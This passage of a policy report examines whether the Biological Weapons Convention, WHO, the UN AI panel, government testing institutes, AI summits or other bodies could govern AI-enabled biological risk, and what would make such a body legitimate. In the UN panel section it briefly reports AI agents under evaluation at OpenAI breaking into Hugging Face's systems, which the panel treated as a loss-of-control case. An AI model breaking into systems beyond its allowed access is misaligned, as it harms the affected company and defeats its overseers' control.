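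Both standing bodies would also adopt their reports by consensus, although the draft allows for minority views. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network that follows the talks, reported that at the February 2026 session many delegates who wanted consensus reports accepted that the reports could include conflicting opinions. Including them makes it less likely that one expert could suppress a finding, but a minister might read that experts disagree without learning that 24 of them were on one side.

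### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, has already run a trial of a two-stage body of this kind with the US National Academies, using AI as the subject. An online meeting in November 2023 represented the large group open to every state, and a smaller meeting in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024 represented the expert committee. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports 38 participants, from 32 countries and all five UN regional groups. One of the two rapporteurs worked at the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and the science adviser came from an American national laboratory.

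The meeting began with three briefings. In one, Nicole Wheeler presented a 2023 report for NTI that she had helped write and that had first proposed an AI-Bio Forum. The participants then split into two groups, which both answered the same four questions: how AI could help and harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help and harm security. Finally, the participants reviewed a draft record of the discussion and accepted it as accurate. They didn't try to make formal recommendations.

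Participants thought language models and biological design tools were highly relevant to the Convention. They singled out protein design as an immediate concern because methods for designing protein drugs might also produce toxic or infectious proteins. They also stressed the gap between a digital design and a physical agent, and knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI. One worry was that excitement about AI would distract governments from older biological threats that were more likely to materialise.

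The scientists also saw ways for AI to help the Convention, for example by summarising states' declarations about their laboratories and by helping investigators trace the source of an attack. The record contains conflicting views on whether AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The optimistic view came from a discussion that left out the cost of running the tools.

Participants suggested that a real advisory body could keep AI as a standing agenda item and write an introduction to the subject for diplomats. They also thought a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists should look at protein design.

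The organisers concluded that the exercise had succeeded in bringing such a body together and simulating its discussions. That seems right, since experts from very different countries produced a sensible account of a complicated subject in two days. But the organisers were judging their own event, they had chosen whom to invite, and nobody had to agree on anything that would cost a government money or embarrass it. The Trieste groups also raised many of the same issues as the online meeting had, and left the most technical question for a temporary group. If a real mechanism worked the same way, its most useful work would come from temporary groups, which are the part a single state could most easily stop.

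Some of the findings also aged quickly. According to the record, protein design tools didn't scale to systems as complex as viruses. Scientists have since used AI to generate working genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. An advisory body that reported only to the conferences held every five years would have left that statement uncorrected for years.

### Why agreement has taken so long

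The review conference had urged the working group to finish before the end of 2025. The group's fifth session, in December 2024, broke down without agreement on the mechanisms. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024), the members' annual gathering, planned two more sessions for 2025, but these didn't produce a final report either. States then added a session in February 2026 by taking days from the one planned for August.

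The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, tracks progress by colour-coding the draft. Green marks text delegations agreed in a formal meeting, and yellow marks text they agreed only informally. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow.

On the session's first day, delegations declined to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Green text is provisional too, since no state has to honour it unless all of them agree on the whole document. A dispute over the last few paragraphs could therefore undo agreement on the rest.

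Several of the disputes in August concerned how the new mechanisms would run:

- **Consensus.** Delegations disagreed about the part consensus should play in the bodies that the report would create. The chair set this aside, along with the question of what the annual meeting of member states could decide between review conferences.
- **Reporting.** Some delegations wanted yearly scientific reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider them. They settled this during the week: the Review Group will report to member states every year, and the conference will receive a compilation.
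- **Choosing experts.** The United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on text about geographical and gender balance. Delegates also couldn't agree on what should happen to an expert who failed to declare a conflict of interest. On the last day they did agree new paragraphs on the composition of the Reporting Committee.
- **Outside donors.** The United States objected to letting the fund for international cooperation accept money from anyone other than member states. Everyone else who spoke in the formal meeting wanted a wider pool. The European Union is not a member state, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute its own money if the EU couldn't pay in.

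The most difficult dispute was over trade restrictions, which countries have argued about for decades. Some countries that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge sanctions and refused export licences, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. This affects the mechanism for science advice because all the proposals are in one package, and some delegates insist that the science and cooperation mechanisms have equal prominence. A state with no objection to expert advice on AI can still delay the science mechanism to gain something on trade.

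According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft's direction, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation on the Convention, among other subjects. But the American positions on donors and experts show that a veto could also come from the United States.

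### What happens in 2027, and why 2032 matters

The working group can only make recommendations, which the next review conference, due in 2027, would have to adopt. In August the chair warned that the group might need to find ways for that conference to put some measures into effect immediately. If the conference only started another process, states might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to act on the results.

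States can work around the five-year cycle by calling a special conference or using the annual meetings. When the 2016 review conference failed to agree on a programme of work, it passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted one. However, both routes need political will, and delegates still disagree about how much authority the annual meetings should have.

Even success in 2027 wouldn't produce advice at once. If the conference took place late in the year and the experts followed the draft's normal timetable, their first annual report would be ready in December 2028, six years after states decided to develop the mechanism. Verification would take longer, because the October 2025 draft proposes another working group on it, which would report to the 2032 conference unless states called a special one.

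The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. States had still not agreed on a report when the session opened. Guterres asked delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could receive the report and states could carry it out "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

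Failure would do more harm than another delay. In August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the BioWeapons Prevention Project's reports, doubted that many states would pay for another four years of talks. He had heard individual delegates wonder about using another forum, and suggested the Geneva Protocol as an obvious candidate. Science advice might fit there as a way to help investigate alleged attacks, and states would not have to negotiate a cooperation mechanism to go with it. That arrangement would suit forensic questions better than general monitoring of AI.

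### What WHO can and can't require

WHO approaches the problem as a health issue. Its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences covers laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and well-intentioned research that others could use to cause harm. It sets out principles and tools for governments, funders, research institutions and others. The tools include laws, codes of conduct, training and review of risky projects. Outside experts advise WHO on this work through its advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research.

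This is broader than the Convention's subject, which is an advantage for AIxBio. GovAI's concern about hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories is mostly about accidents, which a weapons treaty doesn't cover. WHO can also reach the health ministries and laboratory managers who would have to change their routines. However, the framework is general guidance from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wasn't written as a manual for evaluating language models or controlling access to design tools. But WHO's revised 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity includes AI among the emerging technologies whose risks laboratories should manage.

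No state has to follow either document. A government can use them to draft a law, and a funder can require its grantees to follow them, but WHO can't penalise anyone for ignoring them.

WHO has stronger powers. Its assembly of member states can adopt regulations on certain subjects, which bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. The International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks whatever their cause, bind members in this way. The assembly can also adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. A single state can't veto a text, so on paper WHO is closer to ICAO than to the Biological Weapons Convention. But its constitution limits regulations to subjects such as preventing the international spread of disease and the safety of medical products. DNA screening might be made to fit, but a duty to test AI models would be harder to justify.

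Smallpox shows what WHO's recommendations can achieve in a favourable case. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the known remaining stocks of the virus, and WHO teams inspect them. WHO also recommends that no other institution hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, which is in effect an international limit on synthetic smallpox DNA. States accept this arrangement because the disease has been eradicated, few scientists need the virus and everyone can see the danger. Thousands of laboratories routinely use biological design tools, so a similar limit on them would meet far more resistance.

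A treaty would take much longer. WHO's members decided in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted the main text in May 2025, but they left the details of a system for sharing pathogens, their genetic sequences and the resulting vaccines to an annex. States can't begin to ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new target of May 2027, a year later than the original. The annex is relevant to AI because developers can train biological models on shared genetic sequences. Getting WHO to add safeguards on such data may also be difficult, since states have struggled to agree even on how to share the data and its benefits.

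The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is also no longer a member of WHO. It gave notice in January 2025, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO guidance can still influence American scientists, but the US would have no vote on it.

### How well would the work fit?

The Convention's main attraction is that it combines a clear legal ban with a membership that includes China, Iran, Russia and the United States, which no private forum can match. Member states have also promised to prevent biological weapons on their territory, so a review conference could agree that keeping this promise now involves measures such as screening DNA orders. That would require consensus but not an amendment to the treaty.

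The procedure also has some claim to fairness. Every member has the same formal right to speak and object, and 33 experts from developing countries attended the August 2026 session with financial help from other governments and the EU. But when the talks split into parallel groups, some small delegations said privately that they couldn't follow them all because they had only one person available most of the time.

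The BioWeapons Prevention Project notes that biological weapons haven't become widespread, as many commentators had feared they would, and gives the Convention a major share of the credit. A shared prohibition can influence governments even when nobody inspects them. It is less clear how much it would influence a lone attacker or a company deciding whether to release an AI model.

The case against placing the main work there is stronger. Under the Convention a single objection can stop a decision, whereas ICAO's council can outvote objectors. States began discussing the present mechanism before most of the models that now cause concern existed, and it will start work in 2028 at the earliest if the timetable above holds. Companies would contribute a few experts but have no say in which questions to ask. AI would also have to compete for attention with other threats. Khotcholava (2026), in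 *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that reforms must cover the full range, including threats to agriculture and materiel. That makes sense for the Convention, but a body with ten days of expert meetings a year for all of biology can't follow AI closely.

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and describes calls for an international agreement on this subject as disconnected from reality. The August session gives that view some support on binding limits. States could not agree whether to describe possible verification measures as legally binding, and the science section of the October 2025 draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. The objection has less force against shared scientific advice, because states have agreed on nearly all the text on that subject and it is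 held up mostly by the rest of the package.

Of the five jobs an international body might do, the Convention is therefore best suited to sharing assessments. Governments that ignore a non-profit's scan would take seriously an official report accepted by experts from China, Russia and the United States, even if it came later and contained less. WHO is better placed to help with laboratory standards, especially on accidents. Neither is well suited to building screening software or writing reporting templates for AI companies, and neither could check those companies' compliance without powers that states have so far refused to grant.

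Using both would require coordination, which is contentious. In February 2026 delegates disagreed about whether the text should name WHO and similar organisations as possible partners for the science mechanism. Some wanted to avoid duplicating these organisations' work, and others pointed out that no list could be complete.

### What outside groups can already do at the meetings

Non-governmental groups can already register for the Convention's meetings, watch the public sessions and hold events alongside them, without waiting for the new mechanism. IBBIS used a working group session to present its map of DNA suppliers, and NTI used one to promote its statement on AI. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) also set aside an informal session for NGO statements. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers another way to take part. *UNIDIR advances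 dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions the institute has convened on subjects from scientific advice to practical tools.

Non-profits can't vote, and they are often outside the room when delegates write the text. For much of the August session, delegates negotiated in small groups behind closed doors. A non-profit that wants particular wording in the report has to persuade a government to propose it.

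Outside donors might gain a little more access. The October 2025 draft would invite foundations, universities, NGOs and companies to observe the group that steers the cooperation fund, with a right to speak, if they gave at least 20% of the fund's target. Governments and intergovernmental organisations would need to give only 10%. This access would be limited to the cooperation fund, and the American objection to outside donors put even that in doubt. For science advice, the academies' approach in Trieste is more promising. They assembled the experts themselves and gave diplomats a finished example to examine.

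## Could a body made for AI governance take on the work?

The Biological Weapons Convention and WHO have deep expertise in biology but little in AI. Several newer organisations have the opposite background. Most deal with AI in general, and some already bring ministers, scientists and AI companies together. If one of them took on AIxBio, no new body would be needed.

| Body | Who belongs | Legal basis | How it decides | Place of biology |
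|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now part of the OECD | 44 countries | Agreement with the OECD, which rests on a treaty | Usually by agreement of all members | The OECD's reporting scheme for companies covers help with biological weapons |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | General Assembly resolution | "Broad consensus" among the experts | Misuse by non-state actors, but no military uses |
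| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with others taking part | The same resolution | Makes no binding decisions; its co-chairs write a summary | Not a separate theme in 2026 |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary agreement | Members choose which work to join | Some members test for it |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None | Each government or company decides whether to sign | A stated concern since 2023 |
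| Partnership on AI | Companies, non-profits and universities | Charter of a US non-profit | Its board | No programme |

None of them can order a company or a government to do anything.

### What GPAI gained and lost at the OECD

GPAI is the closest precedent for merging a young forum into an established organisation. France and Canada announced it in 2018, and it grew to 28 countries and the EU. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes its work as research on a range of AI issues, meant to bridge theory and practice. The OECD adopted its own AI principles in 2019 and built up expert groups. The two organisations shared most of their members, GPAI's secretariat already worked inside the OECD, and their experts often studied similar questions.

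In July 2024 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the OECD's work on AI merged under the GPAI name. All OECD members joined, bringing the total to 44 countries. The six non-OECD members, including Brazil, India and Singapore, kept equal standing. GPAI gained a larger membership, a permanent staff and a direct link to the OECD's data and principles, but it was no longer a separate organisation that could set its own priorities.

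Outside experts had the most to lose when GPAI joined an organisation of states, because its former steering committee included people from outside government. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a briefing led by Oxford researchers, warns that such committees achieve little when their non-governmental members are there for show (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). GPAI may therefore have lost little in practice, but states will probably end up in charge of any multi-stakeholder body that joins their organisation.

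A biology forum would also have less bargaining power than GPAI did. GPAI entered the merger with 29 members that could insist on keeping its name and on equal treatment. The AIxBio Global Forum has no governments as members, so it would probably become one work programme among many, and would last only as long as the OECD's members were willing to fund it. It would need to settle beforehand who would choose its experts and who could close it down.

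The OECD runs a useful scheme through which AI developers report what they have done under the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed the code in 2023. It asks companies to assess, among other dangers, whether their models make biological weapons easier to develop. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part in the reporting scheme. A few precise questions about biological evaluations, perhaps taken from STREAM, could be added to the scheme without creating a new institution.

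The scheme is voluntary, though, and political support for it seems to be fading. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June didn't mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China also isn't a member of the OECD, which Velasco and colleagues cite as an example of how a secretariat's host can make it harder for outsiders to trust.

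### The UN's panel of scientists

The UN does not have this membership problem. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others could discuss it.

The UN picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The Assembly appointed them for three years by majority vote in February 2026, so the United States objected but couldn't block the decision. The members include two Americans, two people from China, a Russian and an Iranian, and they serve as individuals. When they publish a report, they affirm "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. One dissenter therefore has much less power than a delegation in the Convention's working group.

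The panel worked quickly once it existed. It first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Governments had agreed to create the panel in September 2024, so the process took about 21 months, close to the two years that NTI had thought too slow at ICAO. But setting up the panel took most of that time, and later reports won't need to repeat that step. In September the panel published a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the findings as world leaders were gathering in New York, an audience that few non-profits could arrange.

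Biology has had less attention. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorts its findings into seven domains, none of them about biological risk. It lists the misuse of biology and chemistry by non-state actors among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. The panel writes that studies show AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but that the extent of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but it would give a health or security ministry little guidance on what to do.

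The Assembly's resolution also keeps the panel out of military matters, and the panel takes this to exclude biological misuse wherever it concerns the military domain. It may study a terrorist's use of a design tool, but not a government laboratory's use of the same tool to make a weapon. The Convention bans both, so the two bodies could in principle divide the subject, but an analyst assessing a tool often can't know which kind of user will misuse it.

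Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to build a different kind of panel. They wanted governments to help write its reports, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 states approve the main summary line by line. The process takes five to seven years, but governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. They also proposed that a separate group of scientists write an annual report about the most advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' commitment.

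For biology, the first part of the warning looks about right so far. The damage is limited because there is a separate report, the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the first AI summit. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) points out that it has a section on biological and chemical risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN backed it. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the UN panel could easily draw on the report.

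The panel can also publish briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, and has offered to take on tasks that member states set. Its planned briefs cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and ways of governing AI. A brief on biological misuse would be a modest request for a few governments to make, and the September brief suggests it could be ready within months.

### What governments talked about in Geneva

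The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN (2026) described the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. It wasn't meant to negotiate rules. The session ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

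CADE's account of that summary stresses the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, the need for computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also presents the meeting as mainly about the technological gap. For most countries, these subjects are more pressing than a possible future pandemic. Biology was not one of the four themes, though it could have come up under the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

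The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, show why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue is open to everyone, but governments have the most say in it, so a biosecurity group that brought its proposals there would find most of its allies among the participants with the least influence.

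The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes it as a recurrent meeting, but according to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to the first session spoke about adoption and economic growth.

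### Government institutes that test models

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can run their own studies, whereas the UN panel reads other people's. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No treaty binds them, and each institute answers to its own government.

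Its members founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. By then Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name emphasizes the science of measurement rather than safety. This may not be a loss for AIxBio, because evaluators badly need comparable measurements, and a technical network can keep working when governments disagree about how much danger there is.

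The members have tested models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The second exercise covered more languages, and the third tested AI agents, including on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. One aim was to find out how small differences in method change a score, the same problem that NTI and Concordia AI's new working group wants to solve for biology.

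None of those three exercises tested biological capabilities. The British and American institutes tested them together in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but outside the network. This is probably to be expected, because tests of biological capability can reveal hazardous information, and two close allies with security clearances can share more than ten members can. A biology group inside the network might therefore start with two or three institutes and share its methods and general findings with the others.

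The institutes have access that no convener can match. Tanner and colleagues note that the American centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NTI's working group, by contrast, may discuss only what is already public. But the network can't use these agreements without the American centre's consent, and the centre's own position is insecure. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme, led by the Treasury and two security agencies, to give the federal government early access to new models. NIST, the centre's parent agency, got only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the centre's evaluations.

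China's absence is the other weakness. Velasco and colleagues caution that if the AI summits leaned too heavily on the network, China might feel shut out and lose interest. Its absence also matters for biological testing, because Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download. The NTI group includes Chinese evaluators, so it could pass methods between China and the network even if the network never admits a Chinese member.

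### The AI summits and who would run them

The AI summits have no treaty, members or permanent staff, but they have obtained promises from companies. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with ministers from 27 other countries and the EU. Their declaration named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. In Seoul in 2024, AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Velasco and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise or study these meetings, credit the informal format, because a head of government hosting a summit wants something to announce and officials can use that to get commitments.

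The same freedom lets each host change the summit's focus. The first meeting was a safety summit. France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and added tracks on work, innovation and culture. Its declaration had 64 signatories, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). India's meeting in February 2026 was an "AI Impact Summit". So a promise about biology made at one summit could easily have nobody responsible for it by the next.

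Velasco and colleagues wrote their briefing just before the Paris summit to deal with this problem. They compare four ways to choose the host country:

- **Rotation** is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready.
- **Bidding** finds hosts with money and enthusiasm, which favours rich countries.
- **Regional turns** spread the work more widely, though regions differ in capacity.
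- **Joint hosting**, as Britain and South Korea did for Seoul, shares the cost but can end in deadlock.

They recommend that the summit move between regions, with each region's leading AI countries bidding to host it two years ahead. Past, present and future hosts would plan together.

For a biology programme, the choice of secretariat matters more than the choice of host. At present the host's officials do the work, and much of what they know is lost when the host changes. A formal secretariat inside an organisation like the OECD or the UN would give the most continuity, but it would cost more and take longer to negotiate, and some states might not trust the organisation. Velasco and colleagues prefer a small core team that stays from one summit to the next, with each host adding its own people. Even one biosecurity specialist on that team could keep a list of companies' promises and ask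 the companies about them every year.

They also want to split the summits in two, with a core group to deal with the most advanced AI and a larger meeting to discuss AI in the public interest. Their possible core group has 16 members, including China and the United States but no country in Africa or Latin America, and leading AI companies would join as participants or observers. That group would be good for negotiating about language models, but it would include almost nobody who makes DNA and few of the academic laboratories that build biological design tools.

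### The Partnership on AI

NTI also considered placing the Forum in the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. More than 100 companies, universities and non-profits have since joined. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing large models safely, which shows that it can get competitors and their critics to agree on a text. The UN panel cites this guidance in support of testing models before their weights become public.

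It is doubtful that the Partnership on AI changes what companies do. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen little sign that membership influenced the companies. Baidu, the Partnership's first Chinese member, left the same year. A biology programme there would include neither governments nor Chinese members, and the Frontier Model Forum already gives the largest AI companies a place to work on biological risk. The Partnership would mainly add civil society groups, which a biosecurity body could invite without being based there.

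### One central body or many?

The number of candidates raises the question of whether one organisation should replace them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp considered this question for AI as a whole in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of environmental, trade and arms control agreements.

They find two advantages in a central body. It has more political weight, particularly against powerful organisations with other priorities. It is also cheaper to take part in, because a small country can send one delegation to one place. By contrast, in about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments faced a G7 summit, the Global Dialogue, two more UN gatherings on digital technology and a large AI conference in Shanghai. A ministry with two AI specialists can't follow all of that, let alone a separate series of meetings on biology.

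However, central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change afterwards. As a small example, the limit on military subjects in the UN panel's mandate remains until the Assembly changes it. Strict obligations also discourage states from joining, so a body that aims to include every state has to require less of them.

Two other considerations could favour either a central body or separate ones. When there are many forums, states can choose the one that suits them. This lets them avoid unwelcome rules, but it also lets a willing group make progress when one forum is deadlocked. Separate bodies may also learn to coordinate without anyone in charge, or they may contradict one another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could do good if it dealt with a coherent set of issues, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many separate bodies.

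States have been actively choosing forums since then. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in Washington supporting AI-led growth. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and several European academics, argues for a system centred on the UN because national rules can't contain risks that cross borders. The UN panel calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and sees a UN platform as one promising option, though a UN panel might be expected to favour one. Neither argument is wrong, but China and the United States, the two most important states, are currently building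 separate groups.

Pouget and colleagues conclude more firmly that no single institution can do all the scientific assessment. A report that involves every government will be slower. One that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss what companies know about their newest models. They suggest at least two bodies that share some advisers, observe each other's meetings and agree in writing on who does what.

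For AIxBio, the condition about coherent issues is the most useful part of this debate. "AI" includes chatbots for children, electricity use and the labour market. The misuse of biology is much narrower, and the people who can reduce it are easier to name. The case for one central body is therefore stronger for AIxBio than for AI as a whole, and the same reasoning favours a specialised body over a unit within a general AI body.

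### Four kinds of AI institution

Specifying what the body is for resolves some of the disagreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a team from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists eight functions that an international institution might perform and groups them into four models. Each model has precedents outside AI.

| Model | Precedent | Closest body in 2026 | What it could do for AIxBio | Main difficulty |
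|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN panel | Establish what the evidence shows | Little settled science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO | None | Set rules for testing, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | None | Give more countries safe access to useful biological tools | The same tools can cause harm |
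| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Network of institutes, on a small scale | Develop better tests and safeguards | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from AI companies |

Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should take these roles. In 2023 they found early work on shared understanding and on standards, but little help putting standards into practice and little oversight or certification. That is still broadly true. Trager and colleagues' proposed scheme for certifying countries would fill the second row.

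The table shows a difficulty with placing AIxBio inside any one AI body, because biology needs some of each of the eight functions. A biology unit in the UN panel could assess evidence but couldn't run tests. It could run them in the network, but would have no standing there to advise most of the world. An organisation devoted to spreading access would be under constant pressure to release tools that a biosecurity specialist might want to restrict, although it could also give poorer countries a reason to accept the safeguards.

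### Standing or neglect?

The case for an AI body rests on its official standing. NTI has argued that existing security regimes aren't equipped for AI-enabled biological threats and that an official international forum is needed. The UN panel can put a finding in front of every government, and the institutes can sometimes examine a model before its public release. Biological risk can also reach more readers when it is covered alongside other AI risks. A minister who would never open a horizon scan might read three pages on pathogens in a report on AI. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across the summer's meetings, partly because the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both covered biosecurity.

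The record so far gives more support to the opposite fear, that an AI body would neglect biology. Bodies with broad membership have given biology a few sentences, as in the UN panel's report, or no heading of its own, as at the Dialogue. The summits began with biotechnology as a main concern but moved on within two years. Even the safety report met resistance for concentrating on danger, with Ireland's representative objecting that the 2024 interim version was "excessively negative" in tone. Biology got more attention where the subject was narrow from the start, as in the safety report, or where a few willing partners worked together, as in the British and American tests.

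Timing may explain part of this. The UN bodies are in their first year, and a serious biological incident would move the subject up every agenda at once. But a body that takes up the subject only after an incident can't do much to prevent that incident.

These organisations deal with AI developers, mostly those making general-purpose models, which are also the main topic of the UN panel's report. They have no particular relationship with DNA manufacturers or laboratory managers, and little with the universities that release most biological design tools. So even an AI body that took biology very seriously would be working mainly on one of the three control points.

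An outside group can still get a lot from these bodies without joining them. It could ask friendly governments to request a brief on biological misuse from the UN panel, offer the institutes a shared set of testing conditions, and propose better questions for the OECD's company reports. Each request is small enough for the AI body to accept without changing its mandate. But people who work on biology full-time need to keep making the requests and supplying the expertise.

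## Whom must the body represent, and whose conduct can it change?

When an outside biosecurity group asks the UN panel or the government testing institutes for help, officials will want to know whom the group represents. DNA suppliers and university laboratories can fairly ask the same before they change how they work. But a good answer doesn't guarantee influence. A body could give every government a vote and never reach the graduate student who posts a protein model online. A body could also change the practice of every large AI company without consulting anyone in Africa.

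### Where does the right to make rules come from?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Ruling here means issuing rules and using penalties or rewards to secure compliance. People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rule even if they don't think it is a good one, just as members of a club follow its rules because they agreed to.

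By this definition, most of the AIxBio Global Forum's work isn't ruling, because anyone can ignore a horizon scan. IBBIS rules in a small way when its committee refuses a scientist the data on AI-redesigned proteins. A reporting template would become a rule if a regulator punished companies for not using it. So a body needs more legitimacy as it moves from giving advice to setting standards and checking compliance.

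Buchanan and Keohane reject the traditional view that the right to rule comes from the consent of states, which makes an organisation legitimate if governments created it by the recognised procedures of international law. They argue that many consenting governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so it is hard to see how their consent could confer a right to rule. Consent can also be less free than it looks, because a country has to belong to the World Trade Organization to participate effectively in the world economy, and membership means accepting many intrusive rules.

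Legitimacy can also come from fair procedure or good results, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, called input legitimacy and output legitimacy.

Buchanan and Keohane's own standard draws on all of these. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and act in line with its stated purposes and procedures. Outsiders should also be able to get enough reliable information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals. The standard is deliberately less demanding than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires, and if they all withheld support until an institution met their own ideal, they would lose the benefits of having an institution.

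| Account | Independent convener | Intergovernmental organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Has none, so it can advise but not bind | Passes, for the states that joined |
| Fair procedure | Depends on rules it writes for itself | Gives states a formal say, but rarely companies or scientists |
| Good results | Passes if others use its work and risk falls | Fails if it can't decide in time |
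| Buchanan and Keohane | Lacks formal consent, but can choose to be open | Usually has consent, but may provide little benefit |

The verdicts differ most for the Biological Weapons Convention and IBBIS. The Convention has the consent of 189 states but still has no science mechanism. IBBIS already gives suppliers free software, though it has no such consent.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires the consent of democratic states, so a body could meet that condition without China's agreement. But the body would be much less useful without Chinese laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI companies. The standard was also meant for multilateral institutions, and applying all of it to a small, mostly advisory foundation would be excessive.

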